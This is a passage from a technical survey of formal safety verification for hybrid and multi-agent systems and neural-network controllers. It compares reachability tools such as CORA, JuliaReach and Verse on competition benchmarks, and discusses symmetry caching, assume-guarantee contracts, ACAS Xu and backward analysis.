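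Experts tune their tools by hand for most of these benchmarks. To test the tools without that help, the organisers also generate random problems on the evaluation server, where the developers can't see them beforehand. CORA solved the problems of all six sizes, including one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. JuliaReach used a simple loop that halves the time step whenever the result is inconclusive, and it solved none with more than 100 variables. These results are probably the best guide for an engineer without specialist knowledge.

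On nonlinear systems, a larger starting set can make the problem much harder. The enzyme benchmark has seven variables, and the tools have to show that one of them, x₄, stays below a limit for 20 time units. The table compares the results when every variable starts within 0.01 of its central value and when it starts within 0.1:

| Tool | Start within 0.01: run time, final width of x₄ | Start within 0.1: run time, final width of x₄ |
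|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s, 0.004 | 299 s, 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s, 0.004 | 248 s, 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 s, 0.01 | 1,820 s, 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s, 0.003 | 0.9 s, 0.031 |

With a starting set ten times as wide, the final width grew by a factor of about 10 in JuliaReach and about 200 in DynIbex.

A tool that finishes quickly has sometimes solved an easier problem. In one traffic benchmark, a car must follow a planned path past obstacles despite measurement errors and disturbances. JuliaReach finished in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. But JuliaReach can't represent disturbances that change over time, so it treated them as unknown constants, and its proof doesn't cover changing disturbances such as gusts of wind.

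### A controller that samples 100 times a second

Most digital controllers read their sensors at fixed intervals and hold their output in between. An engineer can put this sampling inside the simulator, so that the system stays in one mode, or can model every sample as a mode switch. Li and colleagues tested both on a single system that moves towards position 1:

ẋ = v, v̇ = −4(xₛ − 1) − v

Here xₛ is the position at the latest sample, and the controller samples 100 times a second. The position starts between 0 and 0.05 and the speed at exactly 0. The horizon is 1 second and the time step is 0.002 seconds. In a second pair of runs, the actuator could only move in steps of 0.05.

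| Sampling | Actuator | Final width ÷ starting width | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the simulator | Continuous | 1.21 | 0.65 s |
| One mode switch per sample | Continuous | 105.02 | 10.33 s |
| Inside the simulator | In steps | 3.46 | 0.62 s |
| One mode switch per sample | In steps | 127.55 | 10.00 s |

The first two rows give the factors of 87 in width and 16 in run time mentioned earlier. With one mode switch per sample, the ranges of position and speed together grew from 0.05 to about 5.3, although the system only has to move from 0 to 1. No useful safety requirement could be proved with ranges that wide. The error at each switch was small, but the run had 124 switches, and an increase of less than 4% at each is enough to produce a factor of 87.

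The stepped actuator widened the reachable set by a factor of 2.9 even with the sampling inside the simulator. Two nearly identical positions can fall on either side of a step and produce different outputs, and the fitted discrepancy bound must allow for this difference at every sample. Li and colleagues recommend putting the sampling inside the simulator unless the sampling times themselves matter, which seems right for Verse.

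Frequent switches don't ruin every analysis, however. The linear competition includes a car brake whose controller switches 1,001 times in 0.1 seconds. Using boxes, JuliaReach took 0.1 seconds to prove that the brake doesn't overshoot, while CORA took 23 seconds. For switches that depend only on a clock, JuliaReach has a specialised method that handles the guards separately from the motion.

### Extending a proof beyond the horizon

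A safety proof up to time T sometimes covers all later time. If the computed set at time T lies inside the starting set, with the same mode and the same permitted inputs, every trajectory is back in a state that the proof already covers. It therefore stays safe until 2T, then until 3T, and so on.

Many systems approach a limit without re-entering an earlier reachable set, but slightly enlarging that set can help. The linear competition includes a line of three vehicles that may lose radio contact with one another. CORA computed the reachable set up to 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1%, and continued until the new set lay inside the enlarged one. This proved the spacing requirement for all time. The computation took 162 seconds, and JuliaReach had no result for that version.

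A car's position on a highway keeps increasing, so a set of positions never returns to where it started. The gap to the next car and the speed can return, so the engineer should write the model in terms of those. Even then, the set doesn't return after a single lane change, because the car ends in a different lane. Fan and colleagues prove a related result for repeated manoeuvres, that safety for one pass implies safety for any number of passes under a condition on the sequence of modes. But if the discrepancy bound is fitted to data, a trajectory that the bound misses could leave the set on any pass.

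The nonlinear competition includes a power network that loses a generator connection for 0.03 seconds. The goal is to show that the reachable set returns to within the starting set after the fault. CORA was the only tool to show this, and it took 299 seconds.

Other tools prove safety for all time without computing how the system moves. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function that is at most zero on the starting set, is positive on the unsafe states, and never increases along a trajectory. If such a function exists, no trajectory can get from the starting set to the unsafe states. PRoTECT found one for the enzyme benchmark in 4.4 seconds. Its certificate for the coupled oscillators falls slightly short of a proof because it holds only to within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

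Such arguments can be very short when the system has a suitable structure. One chemical reaction benchmark requires tools to show that the sum of three concentrations stays almost constant. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the sum can't change. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds, while the tools that track the system's motion over time needed between 25 seconds and almost two hours.

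### Recognising badly chosen settings

A poor choice of settings usually produces a false alarm or a run that never finishes, and the pattern of growth often points to the cause:

| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The set is much too wide within the first few steps | The time step is too long | Halve the step and compare |
| The set widens steadily while simulated trajectories stay close together | Boxes are losing the links between variables | Zonotopes or Taylor models |
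| The width jumps at each mode switch | The tool encloses the guard intersection too loosely | Star sets, or a model with fewer switches |
| The number of branches keeps rising | A loose set meets guards that no trajectory meets, or the switching time is very uncertain | A tighter engine, or merging similar sets |
| Repeated runs give different verdicts | The discrepancy bound comes from too few samples | More samples, and a test on fresh runs |

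Shorter steps can greatly increase computation time. One linear benchmark models a beam with a load on its free end over 0.01 seconds. If the load is constant but uncertain by 1%, JuliaReach takes 4 seconds to analyze the largest version. If the load can vary arbitrarily within the same 1%, JuliaReach has to take 10 million steps of a billionth of a second each, and the analysis takes 869 seconds.

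A stricter requirement can have a similar effect, because it leaves less room for error. In the vehicle line with radio failures at arbitrary times, the spacing variable has to stay above −50 in one version and above −42 in another. For the stricter version, the CORA run used a zonotope order of 800 instead of 400 and a time step less than half as long, and it took 25 seconds instead of 8.

If the time horizon is too long, the analysis raises an alarm late in the run, after the computed set has spread over most of the road. On the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to split the starting set into 13 parts and add two artificial guards to shrink the computed set, which would otherwise have exploded in size. Simulating a few hundred trajectories and plotting them over the computed set is a good check. If the trajectories fill only a small part of the set, the alarm is probably spurious,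 though this doesn't prove it.

The number of branches depends on the engine as well as the scenario. Li and colleagues ran three cars on an imported road network with DryVR and with NeuReach, which trains a neural network for each mode to predict the reachable set. DryVR explored 7 combinations of modes in 41 seconds. NeuReach produced looser sets, which intersected more guards, and explored 49 combinations in 33 minutes.

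A short run time can be misleading because Verse stops at the first assertion that fails. On the curved road, sensor noise made the assertion fail sooner, so the noisy case took 3.5 seconds instead of 9.

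## Keeping the proof tractable as agents are added

Two vehicles with three modes each have 9 combined modes, and ten vehicles have 59,049. N such vehicles have 3ᴺ, because each vehicle's mode can occur with any mode of the others. The continuous state also grows: if each vehicle has a position and a speed, ten vehicles have 20 continuous variables. An analysis that had to split each variable's starting range in half would have about a million pieces to cover.

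Vehicles on a map have more than three modes. The flattened automaton for two cars changing lanes had 11,025 modes, which is 105 squared, so a third car of the same kind would raise the total above 1.1 million.

An analysis can avoid most of this work by building only the combinations that occur, by reusing results between similar agents, or by proving each agent safe separately.

### Building only the combinations that occur

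Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach on a line of vehicles that brake one after another. Each vehicle can cruise at constant speed, brake at 2 m/s² or stand still. The lead vehicle brakes at time zero, and each of the others brakes once a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. The requirement is that no vehicle comes within 1 metre of the one ahead.

Verse builds a tree of mode sequences, called the execution tree, and adds a branch only when some state in the computed set can switch modes. With two vehicles, the lead starts out braking while the second cruises. Then the second vehicle brakes, the lead stops, and finally the second vehicle stops. Verse therefore visited only 4 of the 9 mode combinations and never created the others, such as the one in which the second vehicle has stopped while the lead is still cruising.

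The counts for longer lines fit the same pattern, with stopped vehicles at the front, cruising vehicles at the back, and at least one braking vehicle between them. A line of N vehicles has N(N+1)/2 + 1 such combinations, which matches the 7 and 11 that Verse visited for three and four vehicles and would give 56 for ten.

| Vehicles | Combinations Verse visited | Verse run time | JuliaReach run time | Separation certified by Verse | Separation certified by JuliaReach |
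|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

JuliaReach works on a single automaton for the whole line, so an engineer has to build all 81 modes before the four-vehicle analysis can start. The braking rule makes this harder because JuliaReach needs convex guards, meaning that if two states meet the guard, so does every state on the straight line between them. The condition "some vehicle ahead is within 18 metres" is not convex, so the engineer has to split it into one transition for each vehicle ahead. The four-vehicle automaton then has 351 transitions, which Li and colleagues reduced to 189 by noticing that only the vehicle immediately ahead matters.

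Verse was 42 times faster with two vehicles, 39 times with three and 21 times with four. Each added vehicle multiplied its run time by about 3.4, although the number of combinations less than doubled. Three measurements are too few to predict whether Verse would still be much faster with ten vehicles.

For the two cars changing lanes, Verse visited 5 combinations in 5.6 seconds, while JuliaReach took 241 seconds on the flattened automaton. The steering angles imply speeds of about 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, so the test is informative about the number of modes but not about highway driving.

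The largest scenario had seven cars on five parallel lanes. Verse visited 37 combinations and finished in 90 seconds. This result is more impressive if many of the seven cars react to the others, because a car that stays in its lane at constant speed adds no mode switches. In the three-car scenarios, only one car reacts.

The tree stays small only if the computed sets stay tight, which is why the looser NeuReach engine led to 49 combinations on the imported road network, compared with 7 for DryVR. NeuReach doesn't always lead to more combinations. For two cars on straight lanes, both engines led to 5, and for two drones on a figure-of-eight course, NeuReach led to 7 and DryVR to 8.

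### How uncertainty builds up along a line

An example with invented numbers shows why Verse's certified separation shrinks. Vehicles travel in a line at 10 metres per second, 19 metres apart. One second after the lead brakes, the gap behind it has shrunk to 18 metres and the second vehicle brakes too. Each vehicle needs 25 metres to stop once it brakes, but the second covered 10 metres before braking, so it stops 9 metres behind the lead. Each later vehicle reacts in the same way to the one ahead, so the true gap between stopped vehicles is 9 metres all the way down the line.

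Suppose the analysis can time each reaction only to within ±0.1 seconds, which is ±1 metre at this speed. The second vehicle's stopping point is uncertain by ±1 metre and the third's by ±2 metres, because the third vehicle's own reaction adds to the uncertainty about the second. In any real trajectory, a second vehicle that brakes late stops further along and leaves more room behind it, so the gap to the third stays between 8 and 10 metres.

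Boxes do not preserve this link, so Verse has to allow for the second vehicle braking as early as possible while the third brakes as late as possible. It can therefore certify only 9 − 1 − 2 = 6 metres between them, and only 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 metres between the third and fourth vehicles.

The measured values fall just as steadily, by 3.43 metres with the third vehicle and 3.44 metres with the fourth. If this continued, a fifth vehicle would reduce the certified separation to about 0.8 metres. Verse would then report a possible violation of the 1-metre requirement, although the vehicles stop more than 11 metres apart. A shorter time step or a more precise set representation might prevent this.

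JuliaReach's sets preserve more of the links between variables, and its certified separation stays near 11.9 metres. Li and colleagues call this close to the true value, which they put at 11.5 to 12.9 metres. But a certified separation has to hold for every permitted trajectory, so the 11.9-metre certificate is wrong if any trajectory in the same model brings two vehicles to within 11.5 metres of each other.

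The figures are compatible if 11.5 and 12.9 are lower and upper bounds on the smallest separation, or if the lower figure comes from a model in which vehicles brake slightly later. Li and colleagues give no starting gaps or speeds that would settle this. The results show that JuliaReach's precision hardly changes as vehicles join the line, but engineers shouldn't treat 11.9 metres as a guaranteed minimum.

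### Reusing results between similar agents

A car that starts a lane change at x = 10 moves the same way as one that starts it at x = 60. Once a tool has computed the reachable set for the first car, it can shift that set by 50 units to get the set for the second. This takes much less computation than computing the second set from scratch.

Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, apply this idea to agents that travel between waypoints. A symmetry consists of a map γ on states and a map ρ on modes that together turn every trajectory of the agent into another of its trajectories. If f(x, p) is the rate of change of state x in mode p, the condition to check is:

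(∂γ/∂x) · f(x, p) = f(γ(x), ρ(p))

For shifts and rotations, this means the agent's motion depends on its position and heading relative to the waypoint, but not on where the waypoint is or which way the path runs. A steady west wind breaks the rotational symmetry, because a drone flying north drifts differently from one flying east. The symmetry under shifts still holds if the wind is the same everywhere.

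Their tool, CacheReach, handles each stretch between waypoints in three steps:

1. Change the coordinates so that the next waypoint is at the origin and the path to it runs along an axis.
2. Look for stored results that cover the starting set in these coordinates, and compute only the parts that are missing.
3. Transform the result back to the original coordinates.

The cache divides the state space into cells and stores one result per cell. If a starting set covers only half a cell, CacheReach uses the result for the whole cell. This keeps the answer sound but may cause a false alarm.

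The researchers tested one, two and three agents, with and without the cache. The table shows the times with DryVR as the underlying engine:

| Agents | Simple linear model: without cache, with cache | Fixed-wing aircraft: without cache, with cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 s, 5.6 s | 3.7 min, 3.4 min |
| 2 | 21 s, 9.8 s | 10.8 min, 8.2 min |
| 3 | 31 s, 11 s | 15.5 min, 10.6 min |

The cache took more time than it saved with one linear agent, but it cut running time by nearly two thirds with three. For three aircraft, it cut running time by about one third, probably because their paths had less in common. The linear agents followed shifted and rotated copies of the same S-shaped path, while the aircraft followed random crossing paths. About 75% of the linear agents' results came from the cache, compared with 24% of the aircraft's.

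Because none of these agents reacts to the others, CacheReach can analyze three aircraft as three separate four-variable problems instead of one twelve-variable problem. This simplifies the analysis more than the cache does. CacheReach then compares the aircraft in pairs to check whether any two could be in the same place at the same time. The published times exclude these pairwise comparisons, of which there are 3 for three aircraft and 45 for ten.

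When agents react to each other, only part of the analysis can be reused. In a Verse scenario, a car's motion between mode switches depends only on its own state, so a reachable set stored for one car could serve another. The tool would still have to compute when each car switches, since that depends on the other cars. It could reuse the switching times too if the whole group had shifted along the road by the same distance, because two cars 7 metres apart behave the same at any point on a uniform road.

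Symmetry can also extend a proof to an endless route. Sibai and colleagues describe an aircraft that follows an S-shaped path forever. The path divides into stretches of equal length, each with a building in the same relative position. If the aircraft starts every stretch from the same set of states relative to that stretch, a proof for one stretch covers them all. The proof also covers any number of identical aircraft on such routes, but it rules out only collisions with the buildings.

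*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) applies symmetry before the analysis starts. It checks a single vehicle with a plan of up to hundreds of waypoints. In a plan with 200 stretches, each either 10 or 15 metres long, SceneChecker could merge those of equal length and analyze two modes instead of 200. It also merges the obstacles, so a wall beside one 10-metre stretch counts as a wall beside every other 10-metre stretch.

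If the merged model is safe, so is the original, but a violation in the merged model may be caused by the merging itself. For example, the vehicle may swing wide only after a sharp turn, on a stretch with no wall, while the merged mode combines that swing with a wall from another stretch. SceneChecker then splits the mode in two and checks again, repeating this until it proves safety or no useful splits remain.

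SceneChecker was up to 20 times faster than DryVR or Flow* alone, and more than 30 times faster than CacheReach. In some scenarios, Flow* hadn't finished after two hours, while SceneChecker, using Flow* for its reachability computations, needed as little as 12 minutes. But SceneChecker doesn't check that the symmetries supplied by the user are correct. If an engineer wrongly specifies a rotation symmetry for a drone in a crosswind, the tool could report an unsafe plan as safe.

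### Proving each agent safe separately

In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer proves each agent safe on the assumption that its neighbours meet certain guarantees. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A describes what the neighbours may do and G describes what the agent guarantees in return. An agent meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G.

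The invented platoon shows how much this can save. Each vehicle after the lead gets the same contract:

- Assumption: the vehicle ahead starts 19 metres away at 10 metres per second. If it brakes, it brakes at 2 m/s² until it stops.
- Guarantee: this vehicle also travels at 10 metres per second until it brakes, then brakes at 2 m/s² until it stops. It never comes within 9 metres of the vehicle ahead.

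The arithmetic for two vehicles proves that a vehicle with exact timing meets this contract. The lead vehicle behaves as the second one assumes, so the second keeps its guarantee. The third vehicle assumes that same behaviour from the second, and so on down the platoon. One proof about two vehicles therefore covers a platoon of any length. The uncertainty doesn't accumulate because the proof is about the gap between two vehicles, not their absolute positions.

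Contracts also make it easier to replace an agent. A new contract (A₂, G₂) refines an old one (A₁, G₁) if A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies inside G₁. The new agent then handles at least as many situations and guarantees at least as much, so the rest of the proof remains valid.

Choosing the promises is the difficult part. The contract above does not cover a vehicle that makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². If the engineer widens the assumption to include emergency stops, the guarantee becomes false. The vehicle ahead would stop after 6.25 metres, which is 25.25 metres from where the follower started, but the follower would need 30 metres to stop. The engineer would have to give the follower stronger brakes or a longer gap, then check the whole chain again.

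### When promises depend on each other

In the platoon, each vehicle depends only on the ones ahead, but at a junction two cars may depend on each other. Suppose each car is guaranteed to stay out of the junction as long as the other stays out. If both enter at the same instant, they collide without violating either guarantee, because each guarantee requires only that its own car is out or the other is in. Together, the guarantees allow both cars to be out or both to be in.

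*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) analyzes this problem for systems with mode switches. It defines weak satisfaction to mean that, for any time T, if an agent's assumption has held up to T, its guarantee has too. Weak satisfaction is enough for one-way chains such as the platoon, but not for loops.

Their counterexample has a single state that feeds back into itself, and it is easy to turn into one with two robots. Let a and b be the robots' distances from their own lines, both zero at the start, and suppose that:

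ȧ = ∛b, ḃ = ∛a

If b stays at zero, so does a, and vice versa. Each robot is therefore guaranteed to stay on its line as long as the other does. But a = b = (2t/3)^(3/2) also satisfies both equations. In this solution, the robots drift off their lines together, so neither is ever off its line while the other is still on.

This can happen because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero, so the equations don't determine a single trajectory. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) also warns about circular reasoning and cites a similar example. Most equations for vehicle motion don't have this infinite steepness, but the junction example shows that the problem can also arise with ordinary equations if agents can react to each other instantly.

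Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud repair the argument with a stricter condition called strong satisfaction. Each agent's guarantee must hold at the start. If its neighbours' guarantees have held up to time T, its own must hold for some further time δ > 0 or, if the agent switches modes at T, through that switch.

Suppose the promises fail at some point, and let T be the last moment up to which all of them hold. By strong satisfaction, every agent keeps its promise for a little longer than T. This contradicts the choice of T, so the promises never fail.

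The argument also requires the set of promised states to include its boundary, so the promise can be "at least 1 metre apart" but not "more than 1 metre apart". Otherwise, the extra time might shrink from half a second to a quarter, then an eighth, and the guarantee might never extend past one second. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) proves the guarantee over successive intervals of the same length δ.

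An engineer can achieve strong satisfaction in several ways:

- Reaction delay: if each car acts only on what the other did at least 0.1 seconds ago, its promise holds 0.1 seconds longer than the other's. At the junction, this rules out a simultaneous entry. Under these promises alone, though, neither car ever enters, so the contract also needs a rule about who goes first.
- Spare margin: each agent promises more than its neighbours need. If a switch can change an agent's output by at most β, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that weak satisfaction is enough when the neighbours can tolerate the promised set widened by some amount larger than β. A car's position doesn't jump at a switch, so β is zero for position and any positive margin will do.
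- Robustness: *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) shows that an agent with sufficiently smooth equations strongly satisfies its contract if the promised set includes its boundary and the agent is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe under small disturbances.

Contracts are easy to get wrong by hand. In one example, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud claim that a state stays between 0 and a for all inputs up to a², where a is at least 11. But a switch resets the state to a tenth of the input. With a = 11, the input can be 121, which resets the state to 12.1 and breaks the guarantee. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but a tool that checked contracts automatically would have caught it. The researchers leave such tools to future work. Their evidence consists of proofs and small numerical examples.

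### What the number of agents measures

In *Distributed Autonomous Systems (Benchmark Proposal)*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) published 12 models of robots that travel in formation, with two to ten robots each. The researchers analyzed only one model, which had two robots. The robots started almost 1 unit apart and headed for separate destinations. The researchers used the tool SpaceEx to compute the reachable set of the distance between the robots, and concluded that their centres always stayed more than 0.5 units apart.

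The seven-car problem that Verse handled in 2026 differs from the two-robot problem, so the larger number of agents doesn't by itself show an advance. Each formation robot continuously adjusts its acceleration to its neighbours' positions and speeds. Verse can't express this kind of coupling, so it couldn't handle even the two-robot model directly.

Tran and colleagues made the formation models linear by tracking a point slightly off each robot's wheel axis, then widened the computed distances to allow for the offset. A model of ten robots has 40 variables, but the equations for the two directions of travel are independent, so a tool can solve two problems with 20 variables each. CORA's result on a random linear problem with 5,000 variables suggests that current tools could handle ten robots with fixed communication links.

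The same ten robots become much harder to verify if the links between them can fail. If each of the 90 possible one-way links can be on or off independently, the model has 2⁹⁰ modes, or about 10²⁷. Whether a proof is feasible depends on how many of those link patterns can occur before the time horizon, as it did for the braking vehicles.

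## Agents controlled by neural networks

A neural network controller replaces the engineer's decision rule with a function whose numbers come from training. Suppose a very small network sets the speed at which a car closes in on the car ahead. Its input is the gap g, and its output is the closing speed:

u = 0.5·max(0, g − 8) − 0.5·max(0, g − 10)

Each max term is a ReLU, a common type of hidden neuron that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. The closing speed is 0 at gaps up to 8, rises to 1 at a gap of 10, and stays at 1 for larger gaps.

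An engineer can easily prove that this network never outputs a command to close in when the gap is 8 or less. That doesn't prove the gap stays above 8, because each output changes the gap, and the new gap is the next input. If the car holds each command for 1 time unit, a gap of 10 shrinks to 9, then 8.5, then 8.25, and never reaches 8. If it holds each command for 5 time units, the gap falls from 10 to 5 in one step, even though the proof about the network is still correct.

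### One step through the network

To prove something about the car, a tool has to bound the network's output over a set of gaps and feed that bound into the motion model. Let the gap start between 7 and 11, with commands held for 1 time unit. The simplest method uses intervals:

1. The inputs to the two neurons are g − 8, between −1 and 3, and g − 10, between −3 and 1.
2. The neurons' outputs are therefore between 0 and 3 and between 0 and 1.
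3. The closing speed u is between −0.5 and 1.5.
4. The next gap, g − u, is between 5.5 and 11.5.

The true range of the next gap is 7 to 10. The intervals are too wide because they don't account for the car closing in quickly only when the gap is large. After a second step, the interval is 3.75 to 12.25, although the true range has shrunk to 7 to 9.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes a verifier that keeps this link by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For inputs z between −1 and 3, max(0, z) is at least z and at most 0.75(z + 1). For inputs between −3 and 1, it is at least 0 and at most 0.25(z + 3). Substituting these lines into the formula for u gives:

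0.375g − 3.125 ≤ u ≤ 0.375g − 2.625

0.625g + 2.625 ≤ g − u ≤ 0.625g + 3.125

For gaps from 7 to 11, the second line puts the next gap between 7 and 10, which is the exact range. Bounds for larger networks are rarely exact. If they are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the starting set and computes new bounds for each piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

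### Four tools on 12 benchmarks

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network control, published in July 2026, compares the tools CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion. The table gives run times in seconds on shared hardware for every tool except immrax, and a dash means the tool reached no verdict on the full problem.

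| Benchmark | Outcome | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-car cruise control | Proved | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | Proved | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Simple car (unicycle model) | Proved | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | Proved | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | Proved | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Proved | 33 | 3,466 | – |
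| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | Proved | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Proved | – | 67 | 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Violated | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Airplane | Violated | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Two-aircraft encounter | Depends on the case | under 0.4 | under 0.4 | under 0.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | Unsolved | – | – | – |
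| Pole on a cart | Unsolved | – | – | – |

The tools found the violations by simulation. CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the requirement, CORA recomputes it with reachability analysis to rule out numerical error. JuliaReach simulated the airplane starting at the highest permitted value of every variable, and the airplane left its safe region within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

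The fourth tool, immrax, is very fast but analyzes a different system. It models the network as reacting continuously, whereas in the benchmarks the network reads its sensors at fixed intervals. This difference reverses the result for the single pendulum, where immrax found a violation but the other three tools proved the sampled version correct. For attitude control, the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* is inconsistent, listing a violation in immrax's results table but reporting a proof in the text.

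These networks are all small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Even so, some proofs required splitting the set of starting states into many pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor correct only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower than the benchmark's.

The way a neural network controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One controller was trained on individual states, and the other on sets of states that represent uncertainty. The two networks are the same size, but CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

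The organisers attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear requirement, which lets the craft fly faster when it is further from its target. The small margin between the starting speed and the limit may matter as much. The craft can start at a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation that overestimates this speed by 2% would appear to violate the requirement. JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds when the permitted starting velocities were halved.

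On the pole benchmark, the controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 passes through the network. CORA succeeded after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original set.

### Two cars, one of them with a network

In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the car behind. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. The gap starts between 79 and 100 units, presumably metres. The front car travels at about 32 metres per second and the rear car at about 30. All four tools proved that the system meets the requirement, three of them for the sampled controller.

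This result is weaker than it looks, because the proof would also succeed for a network that never brakes. If the rear car held its speed despite the braking, the gap after 5 seconds would still be about 67 metres, compared with a required 52, and the car would only break the requirement after 6 to 7 seconds. The proof does rule out a network that speeds up dangerously. A horizon of 10 seconds would be a better test, though the tools would have to follow the network through 100 control steps instead of 50.

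### Two aircraft, and the history of ACAS Xu

Much of the early work on network verification used ACAS Xu, the version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It issues advisories on whether to turn, in which direction and how hard. An early prototype stored these advisories in a table of about 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then used Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, to prove properties of individual networks. For example, they proved that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from straight ahead within a given range of distances and speeds.

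Such a property covers a single piece of advice. The aircraft then turns, the geometry changes, and the next advice may come from a different network. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions, refining the grid whenever they couldn't prove safety. They found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed a collision. The result concerns networks trained from an early prototype, so it doesn't show that the certified system is unsafe.

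The 2026 competition includes a vertical version of the problem. The aircraft under test descends towards an intruder that flies level, 129 to 133 feet below it. Every second, the previous advice determines which of nine networks issues the next advice, such as "do not descend" or "climb". Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The altitude difference must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

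The benchmark allows several pilot responses to most advice, but the tools fixed the response beforehand. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and JuliaReach, which analyzed only the middle response, agreed on its four:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always chooses the middle response | Pilot always chooses the response that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
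| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

No controller could have avoided the violations in the bottom two rows. The benchmark allows an upward acceleration of at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that descends at 28.5 feet per second from 133 feet above the intruder, and immediately pulls up that hard, is only 97 feet above it two seconds later. At 25.5 feet per second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above is 99.5 feet above after the same time. The row for 22.5 feet per second is more informative, because the outcome there depends on how firmly the pilot responds.

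The violations aren't near mid-air collisions either, because the requirement tests only altitude and the aircraft are still separated horizontally. They start 25 seconds away from losing that separation, so they still have 15 seconds left when the ten seconds are over.

The two proofs also leave a gap, because each assumes a fixed response from the pilot. A pilot may respond firmly to one piece of advice and weakly to the next, and the resulting altitudes could lead to advice that neither fixed response produces.

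### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Bak and Tran's approach uses backward analysis, which finds the earlier states that can lead to a collision. If none of them is a starting state, the system is safe. The set of these earlier states can be much smaller than the set of all states the system might reach, so the method is attractive when the unsafe region is small.

When there are disturbances, some earlier states are certain to lead to a given outcome, while others only may. Suppose the front car in the first example can change the gap by up to 0.5 in either direction at each step, and a gap of 6.5 or less is unsafe. From a gap of 6 or less, the next gap is certain to be unsafe. From a gap between 6 and 7, it may or may not be. A safety proof has to exclude every state that may lead to danger, so the tool can safely overestimate this set. To prove that the car reaches a goal, the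 engineer can count only the states that are certain to reach it, so the tool must not overestimate that set.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) outlined a method that used the "certain" definition for both purposes. With disturbances, that would miss the gaps between 6 and 7. Their full paper in March, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, defines the two sets separately.

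A network is hard to run backwards because many different inputs can produce the same output. FABRIC therefore encodes the network and bounds on the motion as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, since each ReLU neuron is either on or off. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the whole region in which the system is supposed to operate, and find the smallest and largest value of each variable from which the next state can be in the target.
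2. Use the resulting box as the new region and repeat. The bounds on the network and the motion get tighter as the box shrinks.
3. For a goal, look inside the box for a smaller one from which every state is certain to arrive. FABRIC proposes candidates by testing sample points, then checks each candidate with a sound forward step.

To prove safety over T steps, FABRIC computes forward sets for the first F steps and backward sets for the remaining B. No forward set may contain an unsafe state, and the last one must not overlap any backward set. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC must show that the last forward set lies inside the set of states from which the system is certain to do so.

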